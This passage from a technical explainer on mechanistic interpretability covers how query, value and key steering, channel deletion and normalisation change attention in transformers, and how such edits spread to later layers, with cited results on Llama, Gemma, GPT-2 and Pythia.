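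Other sinks broadcast, meaning that their value vectors have an ordinary length and so add roughly the same vector to every token that attends to them. If the first token in the worked example were such a sink, the deletion would both amplify the other tokens and remove most of that shared vector.

Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2, a family of image models. In the largest version, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while many sinks in deeper layers had ordinary ones. For sinks that looked like off switches, setting the value vectors to zero made little difference to the final representations, but removing the attention to those sinks was disruptive. An ablation on the OV side can therefore make a sink look useless even when an ablation on the QK side would be disruptive.

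These experiments used image models, in which tokens attend in both directions, so the details may differ for text. For language models, *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) traces sinks to a constant vector that aligns queries with the sink's key. This alignment uses some of the coordinates that rotary encoding rotates most slowly, so it persists over long distances. If this is right, a channel that feeds a sink should have a large, nearly constant reading on the query side. Setting the channel to zero would then release attention from the sink on almost every token, whereas replacing the query reading with its average would leave most of the sink in place.

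### Steering the queries

Query steering adds a fixed vector $r$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to a head's query. (Without a subscript, $\lambda$ is a steering strength here and has nothing to do with the singular values $\lambda_i$.) If $k_j$ is now the full key of token $j$, the score changes by

$$
\delta_j=\frac{\lambda\,\langle r,k_j\rangle}{\sqrt{d'}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\frac{\alpha_i'}{\alpha_j'}=\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}\,
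\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda\,\langle r,k_i-k_j\rangle}{\sqrt{d'}}\Big).
$$

A vector changes attention only if it matches some keys better than others, so one that matches every key equally well has no effect, however strong it is. Widening the gap between two tokens' scores by one point multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 2.7.

An experimenter can steer through a single channel by adding $c\,q_i$ to the vector that a head turns into queries. Ignoring rotary encoding, this changes the score with token $j$ by $c\lambda_i\,(k_i^\top h_j)/\sqrt{d'}$, and no other channel contributes. An ordinary query-steering vector pushes on all of the head's QK channels in fixed proportions. Steering through the festival channel would make every word, including "the" and "invoice", attend to "Halloween" more like a festival word does. Multiplying the channel's singular value is gentler, because the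 effect scales with how much the current word reads as a festival word.

Torop and colleagues compared query steering with value steering, which adds a fixed vector to the head's output and leaves the attention in that layer unchanged. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. When the model chose between a true and a false answer in the prompt, its accuracy was 84 per cent with query steering, 79 with value steering and 72 with no steering. When it wrote its own answers, 83 per cent were both true and informative with value steering, 66 with query steering and 46 with no steering. Torop and colleagues suggest that query steering does well on the first task because the model can attend to both answers in the prompt. This fits the formula, since query steering can only change the proportions in which a head mixes what is already in the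 context.

The same property probably explains why queries could be steered at strengths three to eight times larger than values could. With query steering, the head's output remains an average of existing value vectors at any strength, while a vector added to the values can shift the output without limit. For most behaviours, though, Torop and colleagues limited the strength so that a language model judged no more than 3 per cent of the text ungrammatical or incoherent. A model can lose track of what is in its prompt and still write good sentences, and this test would not detect that.

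### Adding one vector to every key

If an experimenter adds the same vector $c$ to every key, the attention weights don't change. Every score for the query $q_t$ changes by $q_t^\top c/\sqrt{d'}$, so the factor $\exp(q_t^\top c/\sqrt{d'})$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of every weight.

A learned key bias is such a vector. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) therefore omits the terms containing the key bias when it breaks down the attention scores in a small image model. The query bias does affect attention, because its product with each key differs from token to token.

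Rotary encoding breaks the cancellation if the vector goes in before the rotation. *RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact* (2026) writes out the exact score, in which the rotation between a query and a key depends on the distance between them. For a query at position $t$ and a key at position $j$, the added vector therefore changes the score by

$$
\delta_j=\frac{q_t^\top R(j-t)\,c}{\sqrt{d'}},
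$$

which is different at different distances. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves a closely related result. Even if every token in a text is identical, so that all keys are the same before the rotation, a rotary head does not in general spread its attention evenly. Pythia has both key biases and rotary encoding, and the expansion of its scores in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) accordingly has key-bias terms that depend on position.

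How much $c$ changes attention depends on which coordinates it occupies. Suppose it adds one point to the score at distance zero. In the fastest-turning pair of coordinates, it subtracts 0.99 points at a distance of three tokens, so attention changes substantially. In a pair that turns by a thousandth of a radian per token, it still adds 0.995 points at a distance of a hundred tokens, so almost all of its effect cancels in the softmax.

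Torop and colleagues prove that steering a layer's attention input is equivalent to steering the queries and values with the same strength, because the accompanying change to the keys cancels. Their proof leaves out rotary encoding, though they say the arguments extend to it with minor modifications. But Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, the models in their experiments, use rotary encoding, so the change to the keys does not fully cancel and leaves a preference for some distances between tokens over others. The equivalence is only approximate in these models, and how close it is remains an open question.

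Similarly, if a steering vector is added to the query before the positional rotation, it is rotated relative to each key by an amount that depends on the key's distance. A vector meant to increase attention to some kind of token may therefore have less effect at some distances, or even reduce attention to those tokens.

### Heads that share keys and values

Llama 3.1 uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of four heads share keys and values to save memory. In Gemma 2 9B, the heads share them in pairs. Editing a shared key or value affects every head in the group.

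Take two heads, $a$ and $b$, with the same key matrix $W_K$. To delete QK channel $i$ of head $a$, an experimenter can remove $q_i$ from that head's own query matrix, which leaves head $b$ alone. Removing $k_i$ from the shared key matrix also deletes the channel in head $a$ (again ignoring rotary encoding), but head $b$'s score then loses

$$
\frac{\big(h_t^\top W_Q^{(b)\top}W_K k_i\big)\big(k_i^\top h_j\big)}{\sqrt{d'}} .
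$$

This lost term contains everything that head $b$ matched against the direction $k_i$, whatever the query token. It is rarely zero, because the key vectors of all heads in a group come from the same $W_K$ and normally span the same subspace, so each head can read the directions that the others read. The term also does not necessarily line up with any single channel of head $b$. If the festival channel were in such a group, removing the "Halloween" direction from the shared keys would change attention in three other heads, including any that use Halloween for a different purpose.

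Value steering spreads the same way. A vector added to one shared set of values enters the output of all four heads, and each head's output matrix turns it into a different addition to the residual stream. Query steering avoids the problem because each head has its own queries.

### Lost attention in Llama 3.1

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, measured how much query steering shifts attention and how this affects a model's other abilities. They steered every head in every layer, so their results concern whole query vectors, not single channels.

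For each head, they defined the focus set as the smallest set of tokens that together receive 80 per cent of the attention, and the tail as all the other tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, the focus set usually had fewer than 30. They then steered Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct towards power-seeking while it processed ordinary text such as maths problems and instructions. The focus set lost at least a tenth of the head's total attention in 31 per cent of cases and at least a quarter in 10 per cent, where each case is one head at one generated token. The figures were similar on prompts about power, at 29 and 8 per cent.

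The steered model's mistakes suggest that it had lost some of the information in the problems. When one problem gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15 and asked for the total with a tip, the model answered that the cost of the pizza wasn't stated. On 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, the same steering at somewhat greater strength lowered accuracy from 75 to 53 per cent. Eleven of the 100 answers wrongly stated that information was missing, which never happened without steering. These errors can explain at most half of the 22-point fall.

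However, the focus set may include tokens the model doesn't need. Luo and colleagues define it purely by attention, so it will include any sink. In the four-token example, the focus set is the sink and the second token, and deleting the channel lowers their combined weight from 0.88 to 0.69 even though the second token's weight rises. A fall in focus attention can therefore mean that a head attends less to information the model needs, such as the price of a pizza, or that a head that mostly attended to the sink has become active. The missing-information errors suggest the first explanation for some heads, but we would need a count that excludes sinks to tell how common each is.

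### Blocking the rerouting

Luo and colleagues first tried to prevent rerouting entirely. Attention stays the same exactly when $\langle r,k_j\rangle$ is equal for all tokens, so $r$ must be orthogonal to every difference between keys. Query steering works only through those differences, so a vector that met this condition exactly would have no effect. They tested a weaker version by removing from $r$ the directions in which keys vary most. Removing directions that covered only 20 per cent of the variance protected the model's other abilities but eliminated most of the steering.

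Their solution, SKOP (short for steering via key-orthogonal projections), tries to preserve only the balance between focus and tail. For a focus token $a$ and a tail token $b$, steering changes the gap between their scores by $\lambda\langle r,k_a-k_b\rangle/\sqrt{d'}$. The average squared change is

$$
\frac{\lambda^2}{d'}\,r^\top\Sigma\,r,\qquad
\Sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[(k_a-k_b)(k_a-k_b)^\top\big].
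$$

They estimated $\Sigma$ for each head from 4,000 ordinary prompts. In the 20 per cent of heads where $r^\top\Sigma r/\|r\|^2$ was largest, they removed from the steering vector $r$ the components along the leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ that account for 90 per cent of the sum of its eigenvalues. They left the steering vectors in all other heads unchanged.

The softmax derivative shows why this should work. Suppose $M$ is the total attention weight on the focus tokens. As the steering strength rises, $\log\frac{M}{1-M}$ changes at a rate equal to the average rate of score change among focus tokens minus the average among tail tokens, with each average weighted by attention within its group. If the score gaps between focus and tail tokens don't change, $M$ doesn't change.

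The table below shows the main results for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model rated power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility on a scale from 1 to 4. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept changes that make the model less helpful, honest or harmless. The other columns are percentages, and the last four measure abilities that steering was not meant to change. SADI is a competing method that adjusts head outputs according to the input.

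| Method | Truthfulness | Power | Wealth | Corrigibility | Exact instructions | Science | Common sense | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Residual stream | 76.8 | 2.49 | 2.10 | 2.79 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Attention input | 81.6 | 2.91 | 2.25 | 3.01 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 35.5 | 10.2 |
| Queries | 66.1 | 2.55 | 2.06 | 3.22 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
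| SADI | 75.9 | 2.58 | 2.21 | 2.49 | 15.5 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 2.51 | 2.10 | 3.19 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

Steering the queries cut the GSM8K score from 75.2 to 22.5, and SKOP brought it back to 66.6 while steering almost as strongly. Gemma similarly scored 79.0 without steering, 20.4 with query steering and 66.4 with SKOP. Luo and colleagues tested only 100 GSM8K problems, so each score could be off by 4 or 5 points. An error that size matters little for a fall of more than 50 points, but it makes the remaining gap between SKOP and no steering uncertain. They also chose each method's strength to maximise steering without considering the damage, so weaker steering would probably cause smaller losses. When they varied the strength, SKOP kept its advantage in other abilities.

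### Whether the projection works for the stated reason

SKOP changes both the direction and the length of the steering vectors, and shorter vectors would do less damage anyway. To separate the two effects, Luo and colleagues shortened the original vectors in the same heads to the same length, at a fixed steering strength. Truthfulness was nearly identical (64.5 per cent, against 64.1 with SKOP), but the average score on common sense and GSM8K was only 36.4, against 62.6 with SKOP, so the direction clearly matters.

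They also split each vector into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and steered only the riskiest fifth of heads with each part separately.

| Vector added | Truthfulness | Common sense and GSM8K | Cases where focus tokens lost at least a tenth of the attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Full vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
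| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, at the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

Across these rows, the damage to other abilities rises with the loss of focus attention. This is good evidence that rerouting causes much of the damage, though none of these controls removes an equal number of random directions. The last row shows that the part SKOP removes can also steer the model. At equal length, it steers nearly as well as the part SKOP keeps, but does far more damage to other abilities.

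Where the remaining steering comes from is less clear. Luo and colleagues suggest that SKOP still lets attention move among the focus tokens, and they say that they have not tested this. The algebra gives some reason for doubt. At any one step,

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[(k_a-k_b)(k_a-k_b)^\top\big]=C_{\text{focus}}+C_{\text{tail}}+(\mu_{\text{focus}}-\mu_{\text{tail}})(\mu_{\text{focus}}-\mu_{\text{tail}})^\top ,
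$$

where each $C$ is the covariance of the keys within a group and each $\mu$ is their mean. The leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ can therefore include directions that only separate one focus token from another, and SKOP removes those too. An experiment that measured movements within the focus set directly would settle the matter.

The projection also depends on the texts used to estimate $\Sigma$. By default, a quarter of them are GSM8K problems, so they resemble one of the tests. With the default mixture, the average score on the four other abilities was 55.5, close to the unsteered model's 59.6 and far above the 26.6 of ordinary query steering. With reading-comprehension texts alone, it was 42.7, so SKOP recovered only about half of what ordinary query steering lost. Luo and colleagues call the method robust to the choice of texts, which seems overstated given this drop. Abilities that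 the calibration texts don't exercise are likely to be less protected.

### Longer texts

Rerouting attention should do more harm when the context contains more distracting tokens. Suppose the token holding an answer scores 10 points above every other token. It receives 96 per cent of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, and 58 per cent among 16,000. If steering narrows the gap by 2 points, these shares fall to 75 and 16 per cent.

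Luo and colleagues tested this by hiding a fact in a long text and asking Llama 3.1 to retrieve it while a steering vector pushed the model to put its whole response in quotation marks.

| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no steering | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Retrieval, queries | 99.5 | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Retrieval, SKOP | 99.8 | 95.0 | 88.2 |
| Quotation marks, queries | 88.5 | 65.5 | 36.4 |
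| Quotation marks, SKOP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 71.6 |

Query steering seems to have almost no side effects at 1,000 tokens, but at 16,000 the steered model loses a quarter of the facts and usually no longer produces the quotation marks. Testing only on short prompts would miss both failures. The result covers only one model and one formatting instruction, and Luo and colleagues leave steering of other behaviours in long texts to future work.

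They also limit their explanation to query steering with average-difference vectors. A vector added to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP activations together, so there is no single term to correct. Attention patterns also appear to matter little when researchers steer a model towards refusing requests. Deleting a single QK channel is simpler. It changes the gap between the attention scores of tokens $a$ and $b$ by $-\lambda_i(q_i^\top h_t)\,k_i^\top(h_a-h_b)/\sqrt{d'}$, which an experimenter can compute from the model's weights and a sample of texts. The experimenter can then use the exact softmax formula to calculate every new attention weight in that head without running the edited model.

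## How a change in one head spreads through later layers

An edit's effects outside its own head are harder to calculate, because every later head and MLP can read the altered output from the residual stream. If deleting the festival channel makes its head write less Halloween information at "pumpkin", every later component that uses that information for any purpose receives less of it.

### The routes out of a head

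Suppose an edit changes what a head writes at token $t$ by a vector $\delta_t$. The stream carries $\delta_t$ forward, and each kind of reader responds to it differently. (The formulas here leave out rotary encoding and treat the normalisation step as fixed.)

A later head builds its queries and keys from the stream. If $M=W_Q^\top W_K$ is that head's QK matrix, its score between tokens $t$ and $s$ changes by

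$$
\frac{\delta_t^\top M h_s+h_t^\top M\delta_s+\delta_t^\top M\delta_s}{\sqrt{d'}} .
$$

The change enters through the query in the first term, through the key in the second, and through both in the third. Wang derives the same expansion for an earlier head's whole output. An edit to an OV channel can therefore reroute attention in later layers, even though it does not change attention in its own head.

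The later head also copies the change, adding $\sum_s A_{ts}W_OW_V\delta_s$ to its output at token $t$. A change at "pumpkin" therefore reaches the tokens that attend to "pumpkin".

An MLP unit with input direction $r$ and output direction $w$ writes $g(r^\top h)\,w$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function that typically stays near zero until its input is large enough. A small change in $h$ may have little or no effect, or it may push the unit past that point and add a vector along $w$, which may point in a completely different direction from $\delta_t$. In GPT-2, the first MLP to receive the change is in the head's own layer. In Pythia, it is in the next layer, because attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input.

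Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, traced how adding a vector at one layer affects later layers in two models. They used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's maths, and added each one to the whole residual stream after a single layer, so the results do not concern single channels. Every token received the same vector. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the resulting shifts were still very similar across tokens one layer later, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift. The similarity then fell, though it stayed above 0.3, and rose again near the output. The later layers therefore turned one fixed vector into partly different changes at different tokens.

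They also tested which route through the last layer mattered for a vector added just before that layer. When they instead added the vector after the attention step, so that it reached only the MLP and the final prediction, Qwen kept more than half of the gain in accuracy. Also feeding it to the values of one particular head restored the rest of the gain, while feeding it to any single head's queries or keys had little effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, skipping attention kept about 70 per cent of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. An edit in an earlier layer passes through many more attention steps, so the split between these routes may well be different there.

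### Which components can read a write

Testing every possible reader by experiment would take a long time, but the weights show how well each one is placed to pick up a given write. Wang measures this with the coupling coefficient. For a component that writes through a matrix $W$ and another that reads through a matrix $R$,

$$
C=\frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|},
$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a pair of heads, $W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $R$ is the later head's QK matrix if the write enters through the keys, the transpose of that matrix if it enters through the queries, and the OV matrix if it enters through the values. The coefficient generalises a score that Elhage and colleagues used on a few heads of small models.

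Singular values make its meaning clearer. Let $a_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared singular values that belongs to its $k$-th input direction, let $b_\ell$ be the same share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction, and let $\theta_{k\ell}$ be the angle between the two directions. Then

$$
C^2=\sum_{k,\ell}a_k\,b_\ell\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.
$$

So $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. Under a random rotation of the writer's directions, each squared cosine averages $1/d$ in a $d$-dimensional stream, because the squared cosines between a unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes sum to one. The chance level is therefore $\mathbb{E}[C^2]=1/d$ for every pair, whatever the singular values. In GPT-2 small, this gives a $C$ of about 0.036.

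Wang scores whole heads, but the formula also works for a single OV channel. The strength $\omega_j$ cancels, leaving $C=\|Ro_j\|/\|R\|$. If the reader is a single QK channel that reads through its keys, this becomes $|k_i^\top o_j|$, the absolute cosine between the two directions.

Because strengths cancel in $C$, a head that writes very little can still have a high score. A chance-level score also does not guarantee that a later component is unaffected. A component that read all directions equally would score exactly $1/d$ with every writer, even though it would receive everything they wrote.

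### The communication map

Wang computed the coefficient for every pair of components in seven models and calls the result a communication map. The models were three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three sizes of Pythia up to 6.9 billion parameters. On average across the query, key and value routes, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs had coefficients at least two standard deviations from chance, compared with about 5 per cent in untrained networks.

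Many of these pairs were less aligned than chance, which means that the later head reads unusually little of what the earlier one writes. The three routes differed in GPT-2 small:

| Route into the later head | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
| Values | 25% | 65% |

In all seven models, more pairs were below chance than above it on the value route, and the reverse was true for queries and keys. An altered write therefore seems more likely to change where later heads attend than what they copy, although the coefficient compares only directions, not amounts.

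Links between heads can also span many layers. Wang identified the head pairs in GPT-2 small whose coupling was exceptional for their route and distance. These made up 6.4 per cent of pairs one layer apart and 12.5 per cent of pairs eleven layers apart. Checking only the next layer or two after an edit could easily miss the heads it disturbs most.

Wang stresses that these links are only possible ones, which a given input may not use. On a particular text, the earlier head may write nothing along the shared direction, or the later head may attend to other tokens. Wang checked whether links are used on ordinary text for MLP units, but not for heads. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of MLP units in which the output direction of one and the input direction of the other have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value, where chance predicts none. The activity of these linked units was correlated, with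 a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. The map can suggest where to look for side effects, but finding them requires running the model.

### Removing a group of linked heads

To test the map, Wang used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the heads of GPT-2 small into densely linked communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads that Wang had identified from their behaviour. Wang froze all 30 heads by mean ablation and measured how much the model still gained when a block of 128 random tokens was repeated.

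| Heads frozen | In-context copying removed | Removed by random heads from the same layers (median) | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 nats |
| The other 25 heads | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 nats |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 nats |

The second row is the most informative because the behavioural test had picked out none of those 25 heads. The first two percentages add up to more than 100, so the two groups' contributions must overlap. The rise of 0.51 nats makes the correct next word about 1.7 times less likely, so freezing the community clearly damaged more than the model's copying. The comparison with random heads covers only copying, so it doesn't show how much of that wider damage freezing any 30 heads would have caused.

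The result held up in GPT-2 medium, where the community removed 93.4 per cent of copying and random heads 2.0 per cent. In other models the controls were weaker:

- In GPT-Neo, random heads from the same layers removed 97.1 per cent, so the experiment shows nothing about the community.
- In GPT-2 large, the community was a quarter of all heads, and freezing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. Random heads removed over 20 per cent of copying.
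- In Pythia-2.8B, the community was so large that half of the heads in the layer-matched control belonged to it, and that control removed 90.5 per cent. Random heads from outside the community removed 2.9 per cent, against 97.1 for the community.

Wang also tested only the community whose function was already known. The experiment shows that weights can reveal which whole heads support a known circuit, but not whether they can predict the side effects of an arbitrary edit.

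### Removing directions that many heads share

Wang also used this map to choose the two residual-stream directions whose deletion ruined Pythia-6.9B's text prediction. Wang took the ten directions that couple most strongly with many heads at once and, because induction depends on position, kept the two that carried the most information about position relative to information about the token itself. Projecting out the pair removed 82 to 96 per cent of induction in six models.

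Random pairs of directions are an easy control to beat, because few components rely heavily on a random direction. A harder control is the two directions along which activations vary most, since many components probably depend on those too. Each table cell below gives the share of induction removed and the rise in loss, in nats, on ordinary text.

| Model | The map's pair | Directions of greatest variation | Random pair |
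|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 0.2% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 1.3% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 0.1% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% / 8.1 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 3.0% / 0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

In the GPT-2 models, removing the map's pair reduced induction about as much as removing the other pair, while doing less than half the damage. On repeated random tokens, GPT-2 small's loss on the first block hardly changed (from 12.56 to 12.84 nats), while its loss on the repeat rose from 0.25 to 11.89, so the model had specifically stopped copying. In the two smaller Pythia models, as in Pythia-6.9B, the damage is too general to count as removing induction. Wang left GPT-Neo out because even random pairs removed at least 60 per cent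 of its induction.

The loss on ordinary text, measured on 32 short passages, is also the only evidence about other abilities, and it doesn't show which ones suffered. Before editing a single channel, it helps to check how far $o_j$ overlaps with directions like these, because if the channel writes along one of them, far more later components read its output than you would expect from its label.

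### Normalisation

Even a component that does not read the edited direction can receive a different input, because a normalisation step rescales the stream before each head and MLP reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Apart from learned gains, RMSNorm projects the vector onto a sphere, keeping only its direction (*Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures*, 2025).

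Adding an orthogonal vector of length 5 to an activation of length 10 increases its length to $\sqrt{10^2+5^2}\approx 11.2$. Normalisation then rescales the vector to the standard length, so every original component at that token is $10/11.2\approx 0.89$ times as large as it would have been without the edit, a reduction of about 11 per cent. Ablation has the opposite effect. Removing a component of length 6 from an activation of length 10 leaves a vector of length 8, so after normalisation the remaining components are 25 per cent larger than they would have been.

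The shrinkage also flattens attention. Suppose the edit applies at every token, all activations have the same length before the edit, and a later head does not read the added direction. Ignoring biases, the head's queries and keys are both multiplied by 0.89, so its scores are multiplied by 0.8. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0, and the weight on the first token falls from 0.64 to 0.57.

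In general, adding an orthogonal vector of length $a$ to an activation of length $\ell$ multiplies the existing components by $1/\sqrt{1+(a/\ell)^2}$. They shrink by only 0.5 per cent if $a$ is a tenth of $\ell$, but by 29 per cent if the two are equal. Calculations based on very small changes miss this effect entirely. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the derivative of RMSNorm as

$$
J=\frac{\sqrt d}{\|x\|}\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right),
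$$

which removes the part of a small change that points along the activation $x$ and rescales the rest. For a small orthogonal change, this predicts no shrinkage at all.

The size of the effect depends on the length of the activation, which varies between layers and tokens. The effect of the vector of length 5 is 11 per cent when the activation has length 10, but only 0.1 per cent when it has length 100. This is one reason steering strengths are so sensitive to the layer, a problem that *Angular Steering* (2025) describes. The divisor at each token also depends on the input, as Wang notes, so the weights alone leave the strength of a path through several layers uncertain, even if every coupling on it is known.

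Rescaling the edited activation to its old length does not solve the problem, because the original components still make up a smaller share of the vector. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared ordinary steering with a rescaled version, and the two behaved very similarly at all strengths. This makes sense, since the next normalisation step would have discarded the extra length.

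### More features than dimensions

Making an edit orthogonal to a chosen set of features protects only those features from side effects. A model probably represents many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition, in which case the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal to each other.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, illustrate this with three independent concepts in two dimensions. A version with numbers puts the features at equal angles:

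$$
f_1=(1,0),\qquad f_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad f_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).
$$

The edit $(0,1)$ is orthogonal to $f_1$, so it does not change its reading. But it raises the reading of $f_2$ by 0.87 and lowers that of $f_3$ by the same amount. Steering along $f_1$ would have changed each of those readings by only 0.5.

If $N$ features of unit length spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, a unit edit in any direction changes their readings by amounts whose squares add up to $N/d$. An edit that leaves one feature's reading unchanged must therefore change the others more. In a stream with hundreds of dimensions, each change may be tiny, and changes too small to activate an MLP unit may not affect its output, so overlap does not always cause a visible side effect.

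Gao and colleagues argue that overlap explains why the same steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others. They steered the whole residual stream of Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B at one layer. For each prompt, they measured how the activation changed when they added an instruction to express the target concept. They then split the steering vector into a part along this change and a remainder. Shrinking the remainder kept the text coherent at higher steering strengths, but the concept also appeared only at higher strengths. Shrinking the remainder also shortens the whole vector, which could by itself produce both results.

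In another test, prompts with similar differences did not respond to steering in similar ways (correlation −0.03). Unseen features that varied from prompt to prompt would produce this result, but noisy measurements could too.

### One token or every token

During generation, a model stores each token's keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them. An edit at one token changes what the later layers store for that token, and every later token that attends to it uses the altered keys and values. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes this as horizontal spread, as opposed to the vertical spread through later layers at the same token.

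Each step to a later token takes at least one layer, so this kind of spread ends at the last layer. An edit can also spread through the generated text, which has no such limit. If the edit makes the model write a different word, that word becomes part of the input and continues to influence the model after the experimenter stops editing.

An edit at every generated token adds up in a way that a single edit does not. Suppose it changes the input to a later head's values by the same vector $\delta$ at every edited token. At token $t$, the head then copies

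$$
\Big(\sum_{s\in E}A_{ts}\Big)W_OW_V\,\delta ,
$$

where $E$ is the set of edited tokens so far. With a single edited token, the sum is usually small and shrinks as the text grows. With an unedited prompt of 100 tokens, an edit at each new token, and equal attention to all tokens, the sum is 9 per cent after 10 new tokens, 50 per cent after 100 and 90 per cent after 900. The strength of the edit has not changed, but its effect has grown tenfold. Deleting a channel from the weights affects the prompt as well, so there the sum is 100 per cent from the start.

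Belitsky and colleagues argue that this build-up makes steering at every token unstable, and propose editing the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. Their results don't really test the argument. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.3 per cent without steering, 76.5 with ordinary steering and 75.8 with the one-off edit, after they tuned the strengths. A one-off edit also spreads, since new tokens read the altered entries and then store altered keys and values. Editing only the values can be enough to steer a model. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) reports that changing them in the middle third of the layers had the full effect in two models.

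Gao and colleagues provide a rough comparison. For each choice of tokens, they looked for the lowest strength at which most outputs became incoherent.

| Tokens steered | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| Every generated token | 50 | 80 |
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Both models tolerated far less steering across the whole prompt than at one token. But the limit was the same for steering every generated token as for steering the last prompt token, so these results show no sign of a build-up during generation. The models generated at most 32 tokens, which may be too few for a build-up to appear, and the limits are round numbers, which would hide small differences.

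*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses a better-controlled design. Every method has the same direction, layer, strength per token and overall budget, and only the choice of tokens differs. The paper argues that this choice matters even when the budget is fixed. To measure build-up itself, an experimenter would instead keep the strength per token constant, edit one token in one condition and every generated token in the other, and compare the two conditions over outputs of increasing length.

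## Why an intervention can show too small or too large an effect

Later layers can hide the effect of an edit as well as spread it. Suppose an OV channel adds 2.0 to the model's score for the correct next token, but deleting the channel lowers the score by only 0.6 because heads in later layers then add 1.4 more than before. Judging the channel by that drop would underestimate its contribution by a factor of more than three.

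An intervention can also show too large an effect. Deleting or patching a channel can put the model in a state that no text would produce, and the output may then change for reasons that have little to do with what the channel normally does.

### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of an edit is the change it causes when every other component keeps its original output. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the responses of later components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. In the example, self-repair is $-0.6-(-2.0)=1.4$.

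An experimenter can calculate the direct effect without an ablation, because the components' contributions to the final score simply add up as long as the divisor $\sigma$ in the last normalisation step stays fixed. Let $u$ be the row of the final matrix that belongs to the correct token, with the normalisation's other constants folded in. Deleting OV channel $j$ then has the direct effect

$$
-\frac{1}{\sigma}\,(u^\top o_j)\,\omega_j\sum_s A_{ts}\,(v_j^\top h_s).
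$$

For a QK channel, the experimenter computes the new attention weights with the softmax formula, then takes the dot product of $u$ with the change in the head's output.

A channel with no direct effect can still be important. The festival channel's head writes at "pumpkin", and another head has to carry that output forward for it to affect a word predicted ten tokens later, so its direct effect on that word is zero. In *The Hydra Effect*, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects. The gap between total and direct effects therefore measures self-repair only for components that write straight to the output, a limitation Rushing and Nanda acknowledge.

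### Backup and erasure

Researchers first saw self-repair in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Simon and Andrew. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues (not the Wang who made the communication map) ablated the name mover heads, and other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over copying the recipient's name.

Most backup heads are in later layers than the name movers. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads copy names in other kinds of text even without ablation. The backup heads also start copying on these sentences if they receive the stream vector that the name movers normally read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the name movers' output usually switches the backups off.

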